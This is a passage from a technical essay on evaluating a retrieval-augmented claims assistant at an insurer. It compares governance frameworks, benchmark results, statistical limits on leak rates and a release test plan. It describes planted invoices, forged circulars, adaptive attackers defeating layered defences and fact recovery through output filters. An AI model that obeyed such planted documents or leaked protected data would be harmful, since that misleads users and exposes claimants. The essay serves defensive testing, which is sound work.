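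OWASP tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents, so its list has better evidence of what goes wrong in practice than any of the RAG frameworks. The incidents do not show how well the recommended mitigations work. The ranking also covers all kinds of language-model applications, many without a vector index, so the ninth-place ranking of vector and embedding weaknesses is no reason for an insurer with a million embedded passages to address them last.

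### The case for checklists

Most of these frameworks are in practice checklists, and many real failures are the kind a checklist prevents. In over a third of the erasure cases that Sun and colleagues collected, organisations had answered late or never. A checklist item that sets a deadline and names the person responsible would prevent many of these failures without a new deletion algorithm.

A shared list also helps when it is unclear which department should handle a problem. The planted invoice concerned three teams, and each could reasonably have expected the others to check what comes through the portal. With a list, one team has to sign for that check. Lists also take little effort to produce, auditors can follow them, and new employees can use them without reading 43 papers.

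Ticking off controls on a checklist doesn't show whether they work. TriShieldRAG would earn a tick for each of its three layers, yet the adaptive attacker usually got past all of them. Sure's scoring has the same weakness because it measures how widely a control is in place, from 0 (not visible) to 3 (a control that the whole company can reuse). An insurer could score 3 for a permission filter that runs after the search and leaves the contractor without an answer a third of the time.

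Adding up such scores makes the problem worse, because a high total can hide a serious failure. Sure does not recommend this, but managers like totals. With seven questions worth up to 3 points each, an insurer with full marks on six and zero on permissions would score 18 out of 21, or 86%. That looks like a good result, even though the system shows medical reports to anyone who asks. The insurer should use checklists to find controls it has forgotten, and use tests to decide whether to release the system.

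### Coverage, and what happens when requirements conflict

| Framework | What goes in | What comes out | Robustness | Compliance | Security | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammann and colleagues | Answers about users, hosting and documents | Risks with possible mitigations | One general risk, plus attacks | Through data governance | Main subject | Literature review; no measured effect |
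| Nouyep and colleagues | Six properties of the deployment | A labelled list of risks | Attacks only | Input for an impact assessment | Main subject; little on availability | 43 publications; tool built, not validated in production |
| On-premises blueprint | Documents, servers and models | A working application | Query rewriting, answer checks | Local processing, access control | Access control, filters, monitoring | Built; not yet measured |
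| AGL-1 | An inventory of AI systems | Controls, records and scores | Outdated and conflicting sources | Rules and audit records | Permissions and limits on agents | Described only |
| Maturity levels | A description of the firm's governance | A level from 1 to 5 | Not separately | A status for each level | General risk management | Described only |
| NIST AI framework | The organisation's aims and context | A process for managing risk | "Valid and reliable" | Accountability; no legal force | "Secure and resilient" | Workshops and public comments |
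| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system | A certificate, if it passes | Through its own risk process | Through its own risk process | Through its own risk process | An audit of the management |
| OWASP 2026 | No description needed | Ten ranked risks with mitigations | Misinformation, poisoning | Mappings to other frameworks | Main subject | Incidents support the ranking |

The NIST framework and AGL-1 have the widest coverage, but the two RAG risk models give more detail on passages and embeddings. An insurer could reasonably combine one from each pair and use the French and German guidance for details missing from all four.

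A framework can cover two requirements without reconciling them. In the storm date example, the permission check and the minimisation rule removed nine of the vote's ten passages, so the vote no longer protected against a false date. The matrix by Ammann and colleagues marks access limits as a control against knowledge corruption. This is right insofar as the limits keep attackers out, but they also removed six of the ten votes. Each cell is either filled or empty, so the matrix cannot show that a control helps in one way and harms in another.

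The meta-model has the same gap. Its seven types of relation connect surfaces, attacks, weaknesses, risks and mitigations, but none connects one mitigation to another. Nouyep and colleagues cite the finding that combined defences can reduce security, but their catalogue cannot record an example without a new relation, such as "weakens".

The other frameworks do slightly more. The blueprint settles one conflict by design, since the researchers accept slower answers from its extra model calls for the sake of quality and compliance. AGL-1 requires a record of every exception to a policy and of who owns it, which at least makes compromises visible. NIST acknowledges that its characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict and expects organisations to weigh them in context, which leaves the insurer to resolve the conflicts. None of the frameworks resolves the conflicts in general, and most only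 list the requirements side by side.

Part of the reason is that the 72 mitigations in the meta-model form 2,556 pairs. Nobody has tested more than a few of them. A single insurer that uses ten controls has only 45 pairs to check. Its engineers and data protection officer can go through them in an afternoon, asking whether one control in each pair removes something the other needs. Most pairs will be harmless, and the rest need a joint test.

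## Testing the requirements together before release

In a joint test, testers run one set of questions through the complete system, with every control switched on, and check each answer against every requirement. Published tests usually cover one requirement at a time, so buyers get separate scores and may be tempted to average them.

### What an average hides

TRC Bench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built around their six dimensions of trustworthiness, is a good example. It measures the following, with about 50 questions per test:

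- Factuality: the share of answers that do not repeat a false claim after misleading documents have replaced the real ones
- Privacy: the share of refused requests for email addresses
- Accountability: the quality of the citations
- Transparency: the share of the necessary reasoning steps that appear in the answer
- Fairness: whether the model endorses a sexist stereotype when its references are biased
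- Robustness: the change in answer quality with 10 references instead of 3

The latest version of the survey has results for 19 models. These are the eight commercial ones and the largest from each of the two open families:

| Model | Factuality | Privacy | Accountability | Transparency | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-pro | 57.1 | 83.7 | 95.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | +4.1% |
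| GPT-5.4 | 56.0 | 80.0 | 96.4 | 70.2 | 18.0 | +0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36.0 | 2.0 | 88.9 | 63.5 | 18.0 | +5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 16.0 | −3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 95.2 | 87.3 | 26.0 | −0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0 | 2.0 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 22.0 | +3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 81.2 | 22.5 | +1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 0.0 | 78.7 | 86.3 | 20.0 | −7.3% |
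| Qwen3.5-27B (open) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 89.6 | 26.0 | −8.0% |
| Ministral3-14B-Instruct (open) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 36.0 | +1.3% |

GPT-5.4-pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have similar averages (67.3 and 67.1), excluding robustness, which is on a different scale. However, GPT-5.4-pro repeated the false claim more often, in 43% of its answers compared with 28% for Opus, while Opus gave out far more email addresses.

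Zhou and colleagues conclude that commercial models are generally more trustworthy than open ones. This clearly holds for factuality, where no open model scored above 6, but not for transparency, where Qwen3.5-27B tied with Opus for first place and all three GPT models scored below all six instruction-trained open models.

An insurer also needs to interpret the scores in the context of its own work before using them. A privacy score of 84 may indicate a defect in a claims department, where handlers need contact details. In the factuality test, a model can resist the false documents only if it already contains the correct answer, and no model contains the insurer's excess. In the fairness test, the model is asked whether it agrees with a sentence "based on the provided references", so a yes may only reflect what the biased references contain. With 50 questions, Gemini's 74% is compatible with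 a true rate from 60% to 84%.

### Setting limits before ranking

Averaging the scores for different requirements lets a one-point gain in usefulness offset a one-point increase in leakage. Suppose system A answers 98% of questions usefully, withstands 91% of trial attacks and leaves a complete log for 99% of answers, while system B scores 90%, 100% and 97% on the same measures. System A has the higher average, 96% against 95.7%, even though 9% of the trial attacks extract a diagnosis from it.

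The alternative is to fix a limit for each requirement and compare only the systems that meet them all:

$$\max_s\ U(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i(s)\le L_i\ \text{ for every requirement } i$$

Here $U(s)$ is the usefulness of system $s$, $r_i(s)$ is how often it fails requirement $i$, and $L_i$ is the limit on that rate. Each limit is a release gate, which the system must meet before going into use. If A's leak rate is above the limit, A can't be released, even though its answers are better. If no system passes, the insurer can release a narrower one, such as an assistant that searches only the policy manual.

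No formula sets the limits, so someone still has to choose them. No system would meet a limit of zero on everything, and limits that engineers set after seeing the results would not rule any out.

### Passing each test and passing them all

Suppose the assistant gives the right amount in 95% of cases, cites the right edition in 95% and keeps protected facts out of the answer in 95%. If the failures never coincide, 15 cases in 100 fail something, so only 85% meet all three requirements. If the failures always coincide, 95% do. With failure rates $f_i$, the general rule is

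$$1-\sum_i f_i\ \le\ \Pr[\text{all met}]\ \le\ 1-\max_i f_i$$

If three requirements are each met 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all three are met together $0.95^3$, or 85.7%, of the time, which is barely better than the worst case of 85%. With ten requirements at 95% each, the worst case falls to 50%.

Separate tests cannot narrow this range. TRC Bench takes its questions from different collections for different dimensions, so its scores don't show how often a single answer would meet every requirement. To find out, testers have to check each answer against all of them.

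### What a clean result proves

Rare leaks are harder to measure than wrong amounts, because even a leaky system passes most tests. The calculation from the drug-manufacturing example also works in reverse. It then gives the highest leak rate that is still compatible with $n$ clean tests at 95% confidence, a formula that appears in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text:

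$$U=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 independent tests without a leak, $U$ is about 0.3%. At that rate, an assistant that answers 50,000 questions a day could leak 150 times a day. Bringing $U$ below 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without a leak, and showing that the assistant leaks no more than once a day would take about 150,000.

The 95% means that a system with a leak rate above 0.3% would pass all 1,000 tests less than 5% of the time, not that the system is 95% likely to be safe.

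The formula also requires the tests to be independent and their number to be fixed in advance. Suppose the 1,000 tests are 20 question templates, each filled in with 50 different names. If only the template determines whether the system leaks, the insurer has effectively run 20 tests, and the limit is 14% instead of 0.3%.

Missed leaks weaken the result further. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that, in the experiment on recovering facts through an output filter, the automatic check detected only 51.8% of the disclosures that human judges found. If the insurer's check missed the same share, 1,000 clean results would be consistent with a true leak rate of almost 0.6%.

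Two controls can fail together, as TriShieldRAG's layers did, so multiplying their failure rates from separate tests can understate the risk of a leak. If a permission check and an output filter each pass 1,000 tests, multiplying gives a maximum leak rate of 0.0009%, but this figure assumes that the two fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that if failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components gains nothing over testing the whole system.

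A better attack can replace a great many test prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures the evidence in a clean result by how much more likely that result is from an acceptable system than from a bad one. A clean result on 520 ordinary test prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it hardly distinguishes the two rates.

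Suppose a skilled tester can break 90% of bad systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attempt is then nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a bad one, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. If the tester could also break 85% of acceptable systems, a failed attempt would be only 1.5 times as likely. Kaur made up these rates for illustration, but in general a high attack success rate doesn't make an attack a good test.

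A leak that testers can reproduce is much simpler to interpret. It proves that the system can leak, whatever the other 999 tests found.

### What 118 papers measured

The research audit in *Protection Is Not One Event* (October 2026) is discouraging for an insurer hoping to rely on published results instead of running all these tests. Liu and colleagues searched three databases up to 17 July 2026 and found 8,978 different papers. They selected 925 by title and abstract and obtained the full text of 824. Two people from a team of 32 independently read each full text, and a third settled disagreements.

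Papers qualified if they tested a change to a RAG system and reported a measured effect on protection or on tracing sources. This left 112 papers, and a check of 1,200 rejected papers added six more. The readers then sorted the papers by main measured outcome, agreeing on about 90% of them before disagreements were resolved.

| Main outcome | What it would mean at the insurer | Papers |
|---|---|---|
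| Copied wording in answers | The contractor reads a sentence from a medical report | 8 |
| Personal identifiers in answers | The contractor reads a date of birth | 6 |
| Reconstruction by another route | A thief rebuilds a report from embeddings | 7 |
| A formal privacy bound or a statistical stand-in | The system has a stated $\varepsilon$ | 6 |
| Blocked access | The search withholds a colleague's claim file | 26 |
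| Proof that a system used certain documents | A publisher shows that its manual is in the corpus | 18 |
| Integrity and attribution | A planted invoice fails to change the answer | 47 |

Only the 21 papers in the first three rows (17.8%) had content disclosure or reconstruction as their main outcome. The audit recorded one main outcome per paper, so other papers may also have measured disclosure or reconstruction.

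Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) reported that their method improved protection, 9 reported mixed effects and 1 found that it made things worse. This record is less impressive than it looks because only 11 papers let the attacker adapt over several questions. The attacker could ask only one question in 51 papers and a fixed series in 31, and there were no questions in the other 25. In the researchers' own experiment, three adaptive questions recovered almost half of the hidden facts.

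The tests also tended to use easy material. The most common test collections, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, contain little that anyone would want to keep secret. Only 16 papers considered an attacker who was an authorised user, like the contractor. Liu and colleagues had serious concerns about the handling of statistical uncertainty in 72 papers, and nearly all the teams had tested their own defences. Papers about defences that don't work may also be harder to publish, which would raise the 92% further.

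### One metric name for different events

Attack success rates and other integrity measures appear in 61 of the 118 papers. An attack succeeds in a poisoning test if the system gives a false answer, and in a privacy test if it leaks personal data. A system that quotes a medical report word for word to every user can therefore have an attack success rate of zero in a poisoning test.

The name of a defence also gives little indication of which outcomes researchers tested it on. They evaluated re-ranking and similarity thresholds on five of the seven outcomes, and passage rewriting on six. A simple program given every technique in a paper predicted the paper's main outcome correctly 53% of the time, compared with 40% for always predicting integrity.

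Even two tests of the same event may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate has meaning only given the attacker's goals and resources, the definition of success and how attempts are counted. For example, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 1% success rate if each try counts separately, but a 39% rate if the attacker gets 50 independent tries and needs only one success.

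The choice of judge can matter as much. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested a United Nations assistant that answers questions from World Bank documents, before its public release. On one set of harmful requests, the official judging model rated 2.19% of attacks as successful, while a second judging model rated 12.81% as successful. The official judge had returned errors on 47.5% of the responses, mostly because they were too long for it, so the lower figure is less reliable.

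The same audit shows that an assistant can do well on one test and poorly on another. The assistant withstood all 100 attacks in another harmful-request test, but it accepted 92.7% of the politically loaded false premises that testers built into questions. The rate was still 53% when testers counted only cases where the assistant could demonstrably give the right answer. The audit is a useful precedent because it tested the deployed system instead of just the model. But each of its four parts used separate questions, and none of them covered permissions, erasure or planted documents.

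### From measurements to a verdict

Someone has to turn all these measurements into a decision. Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, describe open-source software that does this when a team wants to change a RAG system. The September 2026 paper compares a candidate, such as a version with a cheaper model, with the current system:

1. The team declares the rules before the deciding test. These include the largest acceptable loss of quality, the hard gates, and any groups of questions on which quality must not fall.
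2. The software imports scores, costs and response times from other tools and records which tool produced each number.
3. It labels the evidence by strength. A trial run during development cannot support the same claim as a test on questions that the team had kept aside.
4. It checks the hard gates, such as security failures and missing provenance. No saving can make up for failing one.
5. It compares quality, cost and speed, allowing for statistical uncertainty.
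6. It issues a verdict and stores it with the evidence, including evidence against the candidate.

With $\Delta_q$, $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_l$ for the changes in quality, cost and waiting time, and $\delta$ for the acceptable loss, the software promotes a candidate if all hard gates pass and

$$\text{LCB}(\Delta_q)\ge-\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\big[\text{UCB}(\Delta_c)<0\ \text{ or }\ \text{UCB}(\Delta_l)<0\big]$$

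LCB and UCB are the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 and a cheaper model changes quality by −0.004. If the interval runs from −0.009 to +0.001, the model passes. If it runs from −0.013 to +0.005, the loss may be too large, and the team needs to test the model on more questions.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Promote | The candidate passes every gate and saves money or time | A cheaper model answers as well as the old one |
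| Block | The team cannot judge the candidate safely | The test log does not show which passages the model received |
| Reject | The evidence favors the current system | The cheaper model quotes the wrong edition more often |
| Inconclusive | The evidence does not settle the matter | Sixty questions were too few |

Taken literally, the formula would never promote a change that closes a leak but makes the assistant slower and more expensive. The paper also mentions risk objectives, and an insurer would have to add one for such security fixes to pass.

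In the clearest test, on 249 HotpotQA questions, the candidate made about two fewer calls per question and cost less. But quality fell by 0.041, well beyond the declared margin, so RAGWarrant did not promote it. Krueger and colleagues describe the candidate as "blocked", although by their own definitions a confirmed loss of quality should lead to "reject".

On 571 questions from CRAG, another public benchmark, a candidate that made 1.8 fewer calls per question lost 0.005 in quality, which was within the margin. On two other sets, the software chose the same system as a simple rule that picks the highest quality. A promising result with generated answers was based on 12 examples and disappeared in three repeats. In a collection of prepared cases, RAGWarrant's rules blocked 66% of candidates and let through none with a quality loss, while choosing by cost, by speed or at random let one through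 in 25% of cases. Rules this strict will also block some good changes, and the researchers have not measured how many.

Early in the project, one comparison had 49,850 rows of data and an uncertainty of zero. The researchers found that every row contained the same average difference, so the data included only one real observation. They downgraded the result and added a check for this mistake.

RAGWarrant has no human ratings, no results from daily use and an incomplete set of security scans. It also relies on other tools to find leaks. The results show that the decision rules work as designed, but not that firms using them release safer systems.

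### A test plan for the claims assistant

The insurer needs a frozen copy of the system, with one version each of the corpus, model, prompts and permissions. Testers can then plant documents without affecting real letters. They take 3,000 questions at random from the logs, replace the real claimants with invented ones and work out the correct answers. If checking an answer takes two minutes, people can check all 3,000 in 100 hours.

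The limits below are examples that management would have to confirm in writing before the first run.

| Requirement | Test | Release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct amounts and editions | The 3,000 questions, with handlers' permissions | Error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, which allows up to 20 errors |
| Declining | The same questions, plus 300 whose answers testers have removed from the corpus | At most 10% needless refusals, and at most 10% wrong answers to the 300 |
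| Planted documents | The same questions after testers who know the defences have uploaded false invoices and forged circulars | No changed amount and no obeyed instruction |
| Permissions | The same questions in the personnel officer's and contractor's roles | No forbidden passage in any prompt |
| Confidentiality | Software and people check every answer for protected facts; testers with a contractor's login also get ten questions each to learn an invented claimant's diagnosis | Leak rate below 0.1% in ordinary use; no diagnosis recovered by the testers |
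| Erasure | Staff erase an invented claimant, and testers search every store | No copy without a recorded legal ground |
| Audit record | An auditor reconstructs 50 random answers | All 50 |

Cost, waiting time and handlers' ratings have no gate here. The insurer uses them to choose among the systems that pass.

Testers check the requirements together by repeating the same questions under different conditions. When the contractor asks for the date of a storm, the permission check and the minimisation rule are both active, and one of the passages still available may be forged. A poisoning test with full permissions would miss the votes lost when passages are withheld. After the erasure, testers ask the 3,000 questions again to check whether rebuilding the index has made the search worse. They mark each answer against every requirement that applies to it, so the insurer also learns how many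 answers meet all their requirements.

For gates with a percentage, the insurer can borrow a rule from *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make automatic decisions. A limit counts as kept if the whole 95% interval lies at or below it, broken if the whole interval lies above it, and undetermined otherwise. With a leak limit of 0.1%, that gives:

| Leaks found | 95% interval | Result |
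|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | 0% to 0.37% | Undetermined |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.16% to 1.16% | Broken |
| 0 in 5,000 | 0% to 0.07% | Kept |

The upper limits are higher than those from the earlier formula because this interval also allows for error in the other direction. Under this stricter rule, the 0.1% gate requires about 3,700 clean answers, so 3,000 are not quite enough. The insurer could add questions or accept the one-sided limit, but it has to decide before the test. The gates without a percentage are simpler because even one forbidden passage in a prompt is a fault to fix, however many other prompts were clean.

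A system that fails needs new questions for its next test, because engineers may have tuned it to the old ones. A system whose leak rate is exactly at the limit also has a 5% chance of passing the one-sided test by luck, so if the insurer tested it ten times without fixing anything, the chance of at least one pass would be 40%.

Passing once is not enough either, because the system keeps changing:

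| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New invoices and claim files, every day | Intake checks, and a small fixed set of questions |
| New edition of the policy manual | Amounts, editions, declining and planted documents |
| New language model, including a "safer" version | Everything |
| New embedding model or rebuilt index | Everything except the trial erasure, plus a search for entries that staff had deleted |
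| New role or changed permissions | Permissions and confidentiality, and correct answers for the most restricted users |
| Newly published attack | Planted documents and confidentiality |

The judge also needs retesting. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) compared five RAG designs and found that the best design for a given group of questions depended on the corpus. It also found that a single judging model's verdicts changed with the retrieved material and the date. The insurer should keep a few hundred human-graded answers and have the judge grade them again before each test. If the judge's grades have shifted, a better score may come from the judge rather than the assistant.
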